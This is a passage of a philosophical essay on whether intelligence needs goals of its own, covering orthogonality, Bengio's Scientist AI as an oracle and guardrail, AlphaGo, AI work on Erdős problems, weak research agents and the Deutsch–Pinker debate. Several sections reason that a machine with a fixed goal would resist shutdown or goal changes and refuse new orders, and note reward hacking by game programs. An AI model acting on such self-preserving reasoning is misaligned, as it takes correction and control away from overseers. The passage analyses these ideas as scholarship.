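An oracle also has to select what to attend to. If someone asks why a footbridge collapsed, it could truthfully answer that the bolts had rusted, that forty people were jumping on it, or that the council had cut the inspection budget. An engineer probably wants to hear about the bolts and a lawyer about the budget. AI researchers call the difficulty of specifying what is relevant in a situation the frame problem. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) regard the ability to move between narrower and wider frames as an important feature of general intelligence. In their example, an adult playing chess with a young child may realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy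 the game, and let the child win.

To choose well, the oracle has to work out what the person asking wants, but it doesn't have to want the same thing. A librarian can find a visitor the right book on beekeeping without being interested in bees.

The librarian presumably wants to be helpful or to keep the job, and the oracle might need some equivalent. It has one in a weak sense. If its first attempt at a proof fails, it tries another, so its behaviour is organised around answering the question correctly. That is a goal on the definition used here. The oracle also passes Sutton's 2016 test, since the easiest way to predict what it will say is to assume that it will say what is true. It also forms subgoals, such as proving a lemma.

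Something can select information without having a goal. A book's index directs readers to the relevant pages, and nobody thinks it is trying to do anything. But a person chose those pages in advance, and the index can't try something else when a reader's question doesn't fit its headings. An oracle that could answer almost anything would have to try something else in such cases.

So the oracle probably isn't a counterexample to Sutton. It is a better counterexample to the view that an intelligent system must generate its own final goals, because every question comes from someone else and the oracle drops the question once it has answered. This is also all that Chen and his co-authors claim when they say that language models "need not initiate goals".

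### Hume and the orthogonality thesis

The idea that thinking and wanting are separate is much older than AI. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". A man can work out by reasoning that there is a well behind the church, but if he weren't thirsty, he would have no motive to go there. Steven Pinker uses Hume's view to argue that an intelligent machine need not want power.

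On this picture, the oracle is reason without passions of its own, serving whoever asks. But Hume also thought inquiry needs a passion behind it. In a section of the *Treatise* on curiosity, or the love of truth, he describes this passion as the first source of all our inquiries. With an oracle, the person who asks can supply the curiosity.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the modern version of the separation. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Such skill can serve almost any end, so a highly intelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where almost every point is a possible agent. The few exceptions include very simple systems, which may not have room for complex goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to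 be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. Hume's theory would support the thesis, but Bostrom doesn't rely on it. He says that even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, a strong enough standing desire could override them.

Current AI offers some evidence for this. Dung notes in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that developers can train a system to become excellent at collecting almost any reward, including pointless ones. Some game-playing programs have learned to move in circles indefinitely because this earned points.

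The orthogonality thesis leaves open whether intelligence needs a goal at all, because every agent on Bostrom's graph has a position on the goal axis. Swapping one goal for another moves an agent along that axis but never off it.

The thesis also concerns only what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people who start from this modest claim then overestimate the chance of hostile AI.

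### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon think that arguments about AI risk also shift the meaning of "intelligence". They reconstruct the standard argument with two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They accept both, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first premise it means general intelligence, the kind humans have, but more of it. In the second it means instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching a given goal. Humans can ask whether a goal is a good one, so a machine with much more general intelligence should be able to ask this too. If Müller and Cannon are right, no single notion of intelligence makes both premises true, and the argument fails.

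Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary superintelligent program that plays Go. People who worry about AI risk expect it to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off. To realise that, it must already be thinking well beyond the game, so Müller and Cannon ask why it wouldn't also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that a machine could certainly consider whether another goal is better, but its current goal is the only standard it has for deciding. If a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips considers protecting ecosystems instead, it will compare how many paperclips each choice leads to, and will usually carry on as before. Similarly, Dung argues that a superintelligence might write excellent papers on ethics without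 caring about ethics at all.

This seems to answer the objection that the line between the machine's thoughts is arbitrary, since the machine can think all of them but some don't motivate it. It doesn't explain why people sometimes revise their goals after reflection. Häggström suggests that we do so partly because we don't know what our final goals are, and that our flexibility may reflect confusion rather than greater intelligence. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. Both suggestions are speculative, and philosophers disagree about whether someone can rationally change a final goal.

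Even if Müller and Cannon are right that general intelligence includes reflecting on goals, an oracle could meet that requirement. A good oracle could answer a question about goals, such as "Is it worth beating a six-year-old at chess?" It wouldn't act on its answer by losing on purpose, because it doesn't play unless someone asks for a move.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Müller and Cannon also ask whether a superintelligence could lack motivation altogether, and leave the question open. Dung mentions Patrick Butlin's claim that systems trained only by supervised learning, which learn to match the right outputs in a set of examples, can't have goals at all. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, wants to build an intelligent system without goals. He and his colleagues call it Scientist AI and describe it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*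 (2025). In their analysis, an agent combines intelligence, means of acting on the world, and goals. They want to keep the intelligence, restrict the means of acting and leave out the goals, because they fear that very capable agents could escape human control.

The design has two main parts. One produces theories that would explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Suppose a doctor asks whether a new drug will help her patient. The system might give a probability of 0.7 to the theory that the drug works as advertised and helps 60 per cent of such patients, and 0.3 to the theory that the trial was flawed and 10 per cent will improve. Its answer would be 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45. A system that used only the more likely theory would answer 0.6, which is overconfident.

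Bengio and his colleagues also want to use Scientist AI as a guardrail for other systems. Before an AI agent acted, the guardrail would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and block it if that probability was too high.

In June 2025 Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero, with about $30 million from donors, to develop Scientist AI. The full system was still a research plan at the time, so it was not yet evidence that intelligence without goals is possible.

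If it worked, people could still argue about whether it had a goal. Like any oracle, it would have to decide which theories to consider and when to stop, and one could say that it aims at accurate answers. But a system can also be accurate by causing what it predicts. If it predicts a bank failure, for example, the bank might fail because the prediction frightened the depositors. If developers rewarded the system whenever its predictions came true, it could learn to make predictions of that kind, and it would then have a goal in the world. Bengio and his colleagues want a system that fits its answers to the evidence, regardless of what the answers bring about. By Sutton's reasoning about next-token prediction, such a system would have no goal, so he would have to deny that it was intelligent, however good its science was.

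Such a system might also be hard to keep goalless. Someone could ask it every minute which action would most increase a company's profits, and connect the answers to software that carries them out. The combined system would pursue profit, even though the part that did the thinking still only answered questions.

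## Programs that find new moves and new proofs for goals people set

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a Go match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. DeepMind had chosen the program's goal, which was to win. In the second game, professional commentators at first took AlphaGo's move 37 for a mistake. AlphaGo won that game and took the match four games to one, and move 37 became the standard example of a creative act by a machine.

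In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. Early in a game, strong players mostly play on the third and fourth lines from the edge. Move 37 was on the fifth line, diagonally next to one of Lee's stones, and seemed to give Lee too much territory along the side.

### How AlphaGo found the move

AlphaGo used two kinds of neural network. DeepMind trained one to predict a person's next move, using millions of positions from strong players' games. That network put the chance of a person playing move 37 at about one in 10,000. The other network learned to estimate who would win from a given position, using games that AlphaGo played against itself.

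A search procedure combined the two. It played out possible continuations many thousands of times, and each time it followed the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is how well the move has turned out in the trials so far, P is the probability from the first network, n is the number of times the search has tried this move, N is the total number of trials of all moves in that position, and c is a constant that sets how much the second part counts.

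Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 10,000 trials. A popular move with P = 0.5 has had 5,000 of them, so the second part of its score is 0.5 × 100 / 5,001, or about 0.01. For a move with P = 0.0001 that the search has never tried, it is 0.0001 × 100 / 1, or 0.01, so the popular move's higher P no longer gives it an advantage. If the popular moves aren't turning out well, the search will now try the unlikely one, and if that goes well, its Q rises and the search comes back to it. At the end AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

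Most moves that people would hardly ever play are bad. The first network shows how unusual move 37 was, and the rest of the program identified it as a good move. So the move was original and effective, which is all the standard definition of creativity requires. Lee won the fourth game with a move to which AlphaGo had also assigned a probability of about one in 10,000.

### Boden's three kinds of creativity

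The philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity in *The Creative Mind* (1990). Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as the first cook to salt caramel did. Exploratory creativity finds new things within an established way of thinking, which Boden calls a conceptual space, as a composer does when writing a new fugue by the usual rules. Transformational creativity changes the space itself, so people can have ideas that were impossible before. Geometers did this when they gave up Euclid's assumption about parallel lines.

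Move 37 was exploratory, because AlphaGo found it by searching among the legal moves. AlphaGo had no convention to give up in playing it, although one of its networks had given the move a low probability. One could argue that the move was transformational, because it broke a convention that human players follow in addition to the rules. It may have changed how people think about Go even though AlphaGo's own way of thinking stayed the same.

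A transformation can also change what counts as success. AlphaGo could not make that kind of change, such as ranking an elegant loss above an ugly win.

### Jebari and Lundborg on productive desires

AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing only against itself. Karim Jebari and Joakim Lundborg argue in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* that, however good it gets at chess, AlphaZero can't turn itself into an agent that acts in the wider world, because it lacks "productive" desires. A desire is productive to the extent that it can direct behaviour in many situations, usually by combining with beliefs to produce further desires. For example, when a hungry rabbit notices some salad, its hunger produces a desire to eat it. AlphaZero's desire for a winning arrangement of pieces only produces desires about the board. They say that if it instead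 wanted to win chess matches, and knew enough about the world, it would try to persuade people to play.

Their argument has roughly five premises:

1. An agent needs desires as well as beliefs in order to act.
2. An agent is general only to the extent that its desires are productive.
3. A new desire comes either from desires the agent already has or from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection.
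4. A desire can't produce a desire more productive than itself.
5. AlphaZero's desires are all about arranging pieces on a board.

It follows that AlphaZero can't become a general agent on its own.

Jebari and Lundborg define a desire as a disposition to do whatever the agent believes will bring something about, which makes the first premise close to true by definition. The third premise is more doubtful. They point out that looking out of the window can confirm a belief that it's raining but not a wish for rain. This shows that evidence doesn't support desires in the way it supports beliefs, but experience may still cause new desires. A man who hears his neighbour's jazz through the wall for a year may end up wanting to hear it. Jebari and Lundborg could call the neighbour an outside influence, but if every experience counts as one, the argument rules out very little, because a program that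 improves itself has inputs too.

To support the fourth premise, they note that AlphaZero's desire to win can produce a desire to move a pawn from d2 to d3, but not the other way round. However, a woman who wants to win one chess game in Oslo on Friday may come to want money for the train, and wanting money can lead her to do almost anything. They could answer that her desire to win directed all of this behaviour through her desire for money, so it was just as productive. That answer preserves the premise, but it also implies that a narrow-sounding desire can be very productive in someone who knows enough about trains and money.

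A lot depends on whether AlphaZero's desire really is narrow or only seems narrow because AlphaZero knows about nothing except the board. Jebari and Lundborg illustrate the second possibility with an imaginary machine that wants to produce pig iron. It seems specialised at first because it knows so little, but it becomes dangerous once it learns how much ore there is under people's houses. They think nobody is likely to build such a machine by mistake.

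We can test which description of a thermostat is right. Sutton's resident thinks of hers as trying to keep the room at 20 degrees, while Jebari and Lundborg would say that a thermostat on an air conditioner only "wants" to switch it on at a certain reading. If the sun shines directly on the thermometer, the thermostat will cool a room that is already cool, which supports Jebari and Lundborg's description. We can't test AlphaZero this way, because it receives only board positions and produces only moves. It would play the same chess whether it wanted to win matches or wanted only a certain arrangement of pieces. Jebari and Lundborg follow Dennett in attributing desires where this helps to predict behaviour, so by their own standard there may be no fact about which of these AlphaZero wants.

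They are probably still right that AlphaZero won't become a general agent by playing more chess, though a simpler reason is that it can't perceive or affect anything except a board. The argument has less force against a language model that developers have trained to do what users ask. That disposition can direct behaviour in a huge range of situations, so on their definition it is a very productive desire, and it came from outside the model, as the third premise requires.

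The argument also doesn't support the view that AlphaZero isn't intelligent. Jebari and Lundborg define intelligence as an agent's ability to change the world in accordance with its desires, and they call AlphaZero superintelligent at chess. On their account, a cat is a much more general agent than AlphaZero but isn't superintelligent. They think it is a mistake to treat agency as part of intelligence.

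### Erdős problems

Mathematics has recently provided harder cases than board games. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects on a website. The first AI successes with these problems came partly from searching the literature. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports that GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems that nobody had marked as solved.

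*From Solvers to Research* (January 2026) reports a more systematic search of Bloom's list. An AI system screened 700 problems that the website listed as open, and human experts then evaluated what it found. They counted 13 problems as dealt with. The system had found existing solutions to eight of these and produced solutions that seemed new for the other five.

Other solutions from that month were not very original. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes proofs by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro for problems that mathematicians generally regard as relatively easy. One of the problems had already appeared in a Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2012. Another was still open but minor, and known methods were enough to solve it.

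Bloom had criticised the use of his website as a benchmark, partly because many of its problems are obscure. He then built a more demanding benchmark with Tom Adamczewski of the research organisation Epoch AI. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes it. From 652 open problems, Bloom chose the 68 conjectures he thought most interesting and difficult. He required that a human's solution to each would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Each AI model got one attempt at each conjecture, without hints, and with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

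A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. In further attempts, some with bigger budgets, Astra solved three more. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

One of those three was a problem from 1931, when Erdős was 18, that he called perhaps his first serious one. It concerns sets of positive whole numbers in which every selection has a different total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. The set 3, 5, 6 and 7 also has this property, and its largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in a set of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra disproved this by showing that for any fraction, however small, there are sets whose largest number is below that fraction of 2^n.

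How new the methods were is harder to judge. Bloom expected that solutions to these problems would very probably contain important new ideas. But he and Adamczewski warn that proofs of open problems often combine existing techniques, and that even experts can take a long time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one. Astra's disproof of the 1931 conjecture uses linear algebra to build a sequence of matrices. While trying to understand it, Bloom restated it in terms of lattices, which he found more natural. On a first look at six disproofs of another conjecture, Adamczewski and Bloom thought Astra had found three distinct arguments. In Boden's terms, these methods sound like combination and exploration, and Adamczewski and Bloom's summaries don't describe anything like the change the geometers made to Euclid.

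### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. So OpenAI seems to have chosen most of the problems and was also the first to judge the answers.

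Other people are still checking the results. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised 14 others. About 42 per cent of the main results had a formal version in Lean at the end of November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without a Lean check.

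All 68 conjectures in the benchmark were open in August. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, lists 17 of them as solved by 29 October, many in OpenAI's release.

Lean can check whether a proof is valid, but not whether the theorem matters. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory, his field, and found seven of them relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University was far more impressed by a result related to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He wrote that a human who had done it would get "an instant Fields Medal", as Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports. Peter Woit complains in his blog post *Slopocalypse* that solving problems is only a proxy for new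 understanding, which is what matters in mathematics.

Mathematicians will also need time to work out how original the methods are. In August OpenAI had published a smaller batch, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Experts told *Scientific American* that two of the batch's most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

According to Infobae, several mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of the October problems itself. They doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of questions that are so specific or that go against what experts believed. OpenAI didn't respond when a magazine asked about this, and it hasn't published the prompts. If the mathematicians are right, the model was choosing among tasks, like the cook whose employers tell her only to keep the household fed.

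Some software already chooses its own problems in a modest way. *An automated proof that R(B_8,B_10)=37* (2026) credits its proof of a result about networks to a program called AutoMath. The program looks for open problems, queues them and chooses which to attempt, but its developer decided that it should look for them. David Deutsch's stricter test is for an AI to solve quantum gravity and explain why it chose that problem.

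Adamczewski and Bloom say that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much harder than proving them. A lemma is a smaller result used to prove a bigger one. A program that proves an open conjecture without help has to find its own lemmas, so it already does some of what Litt finds hard. But these lemmas are subgoals in answering a question that Erdős asked and Bloom judged to be a good one.

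### Research agents whose papers the experts rejected

Much research is less clear-cut than proving a given conjecture. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished machine learning papers to an AI agent, a program that can run software and carry out long tasks by itself. One question was about the personas that language models take on, and the other was how to detect when a table of data no longer resembles the data that a model learned from. The researchers who had written the two papers then graded what the agents wrote, as they would a conference submission.

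The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 each, plus money for computing. They did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Their early hypotheses resembled the original authors' first ideas. But their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents gave up their best ideas too easily. They tested these ideas on small data sets they had made up or picked by hand, and dropped them when the tests failed. The agent working on the detector tried six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left, it started to argue that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap" and compared it to proof by example.

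The reviews covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. They have published the reviews so that others can check them.

### Motivation or judgement

Some of this looks like a lack of motivation. Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. One declared the project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewing program had rejected the paper again. A person who badly wanted to publish would probably have used those hours.

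But the agents did keep working after bad reviews, and the one with the detector revised its paper ten times. The AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later raised, but mixed them with trivial ones, and the agents gave them all about the same weight. When a reviewer said that the evidence was too thin, the agents added caveats instead of collecting better evidence.

Kirgis and his colleagues also repeated the detector experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, this time using a loop that supplied persistence from outside by restarting the agent whenever it stopped with money left. The agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, but it still ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. One run with a different model can't settle whether more persistence would have saved the first two papers, but it suggests that it wouldn't have.

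One could reply that judgement depends on motivation, since someone who really wanted to know whether the detector was possible might not have been satisfied with six quick failures. That's plausible for people, but even a bored student who only wanted a publication should have seen that six failures don't show that a seventh attempt would fail. She would need to understand what a good paper requires and care about producing one, but the question could have come from her supervisor. The agents also had the goal of producing a good paper, at least in the sense that the researchers assigned it and the agents worked towards it for days.

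So poor judgement seems the better explanation, though Kirgis's co-authors disagree among themselves. Some see a lack of creativity, and others think the agents got locked into an early belief. The contrast with mathematics also supports this explanation. In Epoch AI's benchmark, the agent can use Lean to check whether it has a proof, and the set-up keeps it working until it succeeds or reaches a limit, so it never has to decide whether its result is good enough. The agents that wrote papers had to decide this constantly, and did so badly.

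### Creativity under a given goal

A doctoral student who disproved Erdős's 1931 conjecture at her supervisor's suggestion would, like the butler, be pursuing a goal someone else set, and she would be no less intelligent for it. Anyone who denies that creativity in pursuing a given goal is a sign of intelligence has to explain what she has that Astra lacks. One possible difference is that she could have worked on something else, but that played no part in finding the proof.

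To disprove the conjecture, Astra must have had some way of telling promising ideas from hopeless ones, because there are too many possibilities for brute force, as with the look-up table. That is good evidence of intelligence in the sense of competence, and it would be equally good evidence if Astra had thought of the question itself. Another answer is that Astra might have found the disproof without intelligence, as evolution produced wings. But evolution had hundreds of millions of years and a vast number of animals, while Astra took about 27 hours for its cheaper disproof.

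The sceptic has a stronger case that intelligence includes knowing which problems are worth solving. Erdős and Bloom made that judgement for the benchmark, and Kirgis's agents did poorly even at judging what would count as a good answer. But the agents may not need desires of their own to improve. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that an AI reviewer that could reliably judge the quality of research might allow quick progress through reinforcement learning. They can't yet say whether today's AI reviewers are that good, because both papers deserved to fail, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. If such training worked, the agents would have learned better judgement from a reward that someone else chose.

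## David Deutsch and Steven Pinker on whether a creative machine can be obedient

Kirgis and colleagues suggested that research agents might learn better judgement from a reward that someone else chose. The physicist David Deutsch doubts that such training could ever produce general intelligence. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he argues that a thinking machine has to make and revise its own objectives. He says external rewards and punishments would be "poison" to it if they dominated its decisions, as they are to creative thought in people. Sutton, however, accepts a reward function that someone else chose.

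### Thinking as the creation of explanations

Deutsch reserves the word "thinking" for processes that can create explanations. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people gain knowledge by making guesses and then criticising them. Even copying someone takes guesswork. A girl who watches her father cut a groove in some wood and fill it with dry kindling has to guess that he is making a fire. Otherwise she can't tell which of his movements matter, and she might copy him scratching his nose. Deutsch adds that updating the probabilities of guesses isn't enough, because it only helps people choose among guesses they already have.

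Deutsch thinks people arrive at their aims in the same way. "Objectives are ideas like any others," he writes, and people create and improve them during the search for understanding, so no one could write down the target of that search at the start.

A chess program does have such a target, which is checkmate or, failing that, a draw. Deutsch says that every improvement in these programs since Alan Turing's first design in 1948, apart from faster computers that let them examine more moves toward the same goal, came from confining their attention more narrowly to moves likely to achieve it. An AGI could also learn to win at chess, but it could choose not to win, switch to the most interesting continuation in the middle of a game, or invent another game. A chess program can't consider any of these options, and Deutsch thinks this inability is the means by which it plays.

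The player who got bored with the coin game lost points on Legg and Hutter's measure because she guessed in a pattern she liked. Deutsch would count her ability to do that as part of her intelligence. But he doesn't predict that a machine with this ability would constantly rebel, since a pianist who is free to walk out of a concert nearly always plays to the end.

### The argument from uranium

Deutsch defended this view against the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker in Walker's podcast episode *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. Pinker asked why a powerful computer would care whether it was a slave, given Hume's point that goals are independent of intelligence. Deutsch answered that he wouldn't call a machine general if it was happy to serve forever, and that creativity and obedience contradict each other.

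His argument starts with electricity. Suppose someone in 1900 had asked what people would need to know in order to produce as much electricity as they wanted in 2000. Nobody would have mentioned the properties of the uranium atom, which physicists had hardly begun to explore. A machine from 1900 that was unable to think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power. The rest of the argument goes roughly like this:

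1. Nobody can foresee all the knowledge that solving a problem will take.
2. A system that can't consider some ideas will therefore reach a dead end sooner or later.
3. A creative system has to choose between lines of inquiry, and it needs values to do so.
4. If those values can't change, the system will also reach a dead end, once it has explored everything they allow.
5. So a creative system must be able to change its values.

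The first premise is hard to deny, and the history of uranium supports it even better than Deutsch's example does. In 1938, chemists who were bombarding uranium with neutrons found that its atoms could split. They had expected to make heavier elements and weren't looking for a source of electricity.

The second premise is less secure. A chess program can't think about uranium and has never needed to. Deutsch anticipated the reply that only big advances need unforeseeable knowledge, and answered that small advances always run into a dead end. That may be true in the long run, but then the argument is about machines that can keep making progress without limit. A machine might need much less than that to find one cure, or to disprove one of Erdős's conjectures, as Astra did.

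Deutsch's own account of prehistory also suggests that creative beings can be obedient. He thinks that for hundreds of thousands of years people used their creative brains almost entirely to copy their elders faithfully. Their societies punished novelty so thoroughly that adults could no longer even consider doing things differently, so almost nobody invented anything. If this is right, creative beings were obedient for most of their existence. It would show that obedience stops progress, but not that an obedient creature can't be creative. The history is speculative, since we know very little about how people raised children 100,000 years ago. Deutsch mentions a rival view that stresses population size, but he denies that this has ever been the biggest factor.

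### Pinker's replies

Pinker accepted that a creative machine might need access to any kind of knowledge, but he asked why its goals should be equally unconstrained. He used "goal" to mean only a state that a system works to reach, as a thermostat does. Deutsch replied that a thermostat isn't creative. He argued that a creative machine in 1900 would have had to decide whether to pursue steam engines, electrochemistry or solar energy, and would have needed values to do so.

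Pinker replied mainly that people could set a machine the problem of finding a new melody, story or cure. The machine would need freedom in how it worked on the problem, but it wouldn't want to get up and walk around unless someone had programmed that drive into it. He also doubted that setting a machine free would be a good way to get answers. Even chess has far too many possibilities to examine, so a machine that considered everything would waste most of its time.

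Deutsch said that he wasn't talking about a drive to explore. He concluded that a creative machine must be able to change its values. A machine could have this ability without longing for independence. Pinker's remark about walking around answers Deutsch's further prediction that AGIs would revolt if people enslaved them, but it doesn't address his argument about dead ends. Pinker's question about goals is a stronger objection, because Deutsch had moved from limits on what a machine can think about to limits on what it can value, and these may have different effects.

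They also disagreed about whether an obedient creative machine already exists. Pinker thought ChatGPT was pretty creative, and he cited a poem about electrons that Deutsch had put on his own website. Deutsch replied that even a calculator can produce a number that nobody has seen before. That comparison is unfair to the poem by the standard definition of creativity, because the number is only new, while a poem can also be good. But Deutsch means the creation of explanations, and a good poem may not count as that. So part of the dispute is about what counts as creative, and Pinker could stop calling ChatGPT creative and still have the kind of machine he wants. He told Deutsch that he'd rather AI systems were tools than agents or rivals, and that he wasn't sure anyone needed an AGI.

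### From new methods to new final goals

Suppose researchers set a machine the problem of curing a form of blindness. At first it favours drugs that are cheap to test and resemble earlier successes. After twelve of them fail, it concludes that it has been too cautious and begins to favour stranger ideas, such as growing a new retina. It has changed the values by which it chooses between lines of inquiry, as Deutsch says it must, but it did so because its goal is still to cure blindness. This is no more than the hired cook does in giving up on the shop and trying a neighbour.

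This is the weakest step in Deutsch's argument. His premises support the ability to revise methods and subgoals, but he needs them to support revising final goals too. He could fill the gap with cases in which the final goal itself is the obstacle.

A machine that only wanted electricity might still discover that uranium atoms split. People with only that goal would have had little reason to do the experiment, but the machine could notice that useful discoveries often come from research with no obvious use, and set aside some of its time for that. Bostrom similarly says that agents will value information as a means to many different final goals. The machine might give up on a puzzle earlier than a curious person would, which would make it a worse researcher, but its designers could correct this by telling it to persist longer.

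A better case is one where the measure of success is wrong. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* describes an argument by Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind about how Einstein found general relativity, his theory of gravity. Newton's theory fitted the observations of the time extremely well, except for a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had blamed on an undiscovered planet. Zahavy thinks a system built to reduce its prediction errors would also have added a planet, and would have had no reason to rethink space and time.

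This shows that reducing prediction errors is a poor goal for a physicist, but a better goal might have been enough to prompt a search for a new theory. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly across any distance, which conflicts with Einstein's earlier discovery that nothing travels faster than light. A machine with the fixed goal of making physics consistent would have had a reason to look for a theory that resolved the conflict.

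Sometimes the goal makes no sense. For centuries, doctors tried to balance four fluids, or humours, in their patients. A machine that had this as its final goal and understood medicine would discover that illness isn't an imbalance of humours. It might then report that balancing them was pointless, and either stop or carry on anyway. A doctor who wanted her patients to be well would go on to ask what was making them ill. So Deutsch is right that a fixed final goal can lead to a dead end, but the doctor avoids it because she has a broader goal, which she doesn't need to change.

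Deutsch could answer that the broader goal may contain mistakes too. Doctors' idea of health has changed, for example, since they treated homosexuality as a disease. Since nobody can be sure of having written down a goal without errors, he'd say that a machine should be able to correct any errors in its goal. That is a good reason to want such a machine, but a weaker argument about what intelligence requires, because a machine with a mistaken goal could still work out brilliantly how to achieve it.

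### Bostrom and Totschnig on changing a final goal

Bostrom argues that an intelligent agent will usually try to keep its final goals. An agent is more likely to achieve a goal if it still has that goal in the future, so it has a reason now to prevent the goal from changing. The argument doesn't cover subgoals, which Bostrom expects intelligent agents to change routinely as they learn.

Suppose a machine's only final goal is to find cures, and it considers becoming a composer instead. It expects to find 100 cures if it stays as it is and 5 if it changes. Like Häggström's paperclip machine, it judges the change by its present goal, so it keeps that goal.

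Bostrom allows exceptions. Suppose hospitals will share their records only with a machine that cares about patients' privacy for its own sake, and can check that it does. If the machine expects to find 150 cures with those records, it has a good reason to adopt patients' privacy as a second final goal. An agent may also have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Bostrom mentions someone who decides to have a child and expects to come to value the child for its own sake, although they may not even like children now. In all these cases the agent changes its goals because its present goals favour the change.

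Bostrom's argument is also awkward for Pinker. If a machine's only goal is to find cures, it has a reason to stop people from switching it off or changing its goal. If its owners tell it to write melodies instead, it has a reason to refuse, even though nobody gave it a desire for freedom. Giving a machine a fixed goal therefore doesn't make it obedient. To be obedient, it would need a final goal like doing what people ask, and Pinker would need to explain how to give it that goal.

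*Fully Autonomous AI* (Totschnig, 2020) objects to what it calls the finality argument, which holds that a rational agent will never change its final goal. Totschnig thinks an artificial agent could be autonomous in the strong sense used by philosophers since Kant, and choose its own goal, because an agent's goals depend on how it understands the world.

First, an agent's understanding affects what its goal means. Totschnig takes an example from the philosopher Steve Petersen about a machine that wants to make as many paperclips as possible. If it turned all the paper and all the people into paperclips, there would be nothing left to clip and nobody to clip it, and the machine would have to decide whether these objects were still paperclips. Totschnig argues that a technical description of their shape and alloy wouldn't entirely solve the problem. Scientists define the metre, for example,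 as the distance light travels through a vacuum in a certain fraction of a second, and all of these terms depend on theories that could turn out to be wrong. Someone who received an order from 1750 to collect phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, would have to work out what to do instead.

Totschnig thinks that we can't predict how a very intelligent machine would reinterpret its goal, and that by reinterpreting it the machine would in effect be choosing its own goal. The first point seems right, but the second doesn't follow. A woman who has devoted her life to saving whales, believing they are fish, will go on saving them when she learns that they are mammals. She has the same goal, though she now describes it differently. An order to collect phlogiston is a harder case, because phlogiston doesn't exist, but even then one would probably ask what the person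 who gave the order wanted.

Totschnig's second argument, which he calls incontrovertible, is about whether a goal is valid. A general intelligence would understand what goals are, including that a goal gets its authority from some value or principle behind it. It would therefore not accept just any goal people gave it, but would adopt one that seemed valid in light of the values it recognised. Totschnig doesn't say which values these would be, because philosophers disagree about where values come from. He considers four possible sources (the objective world, reason, evolution and the agent's own will) and thinks a general AI would change its original goal whichever is the true one.

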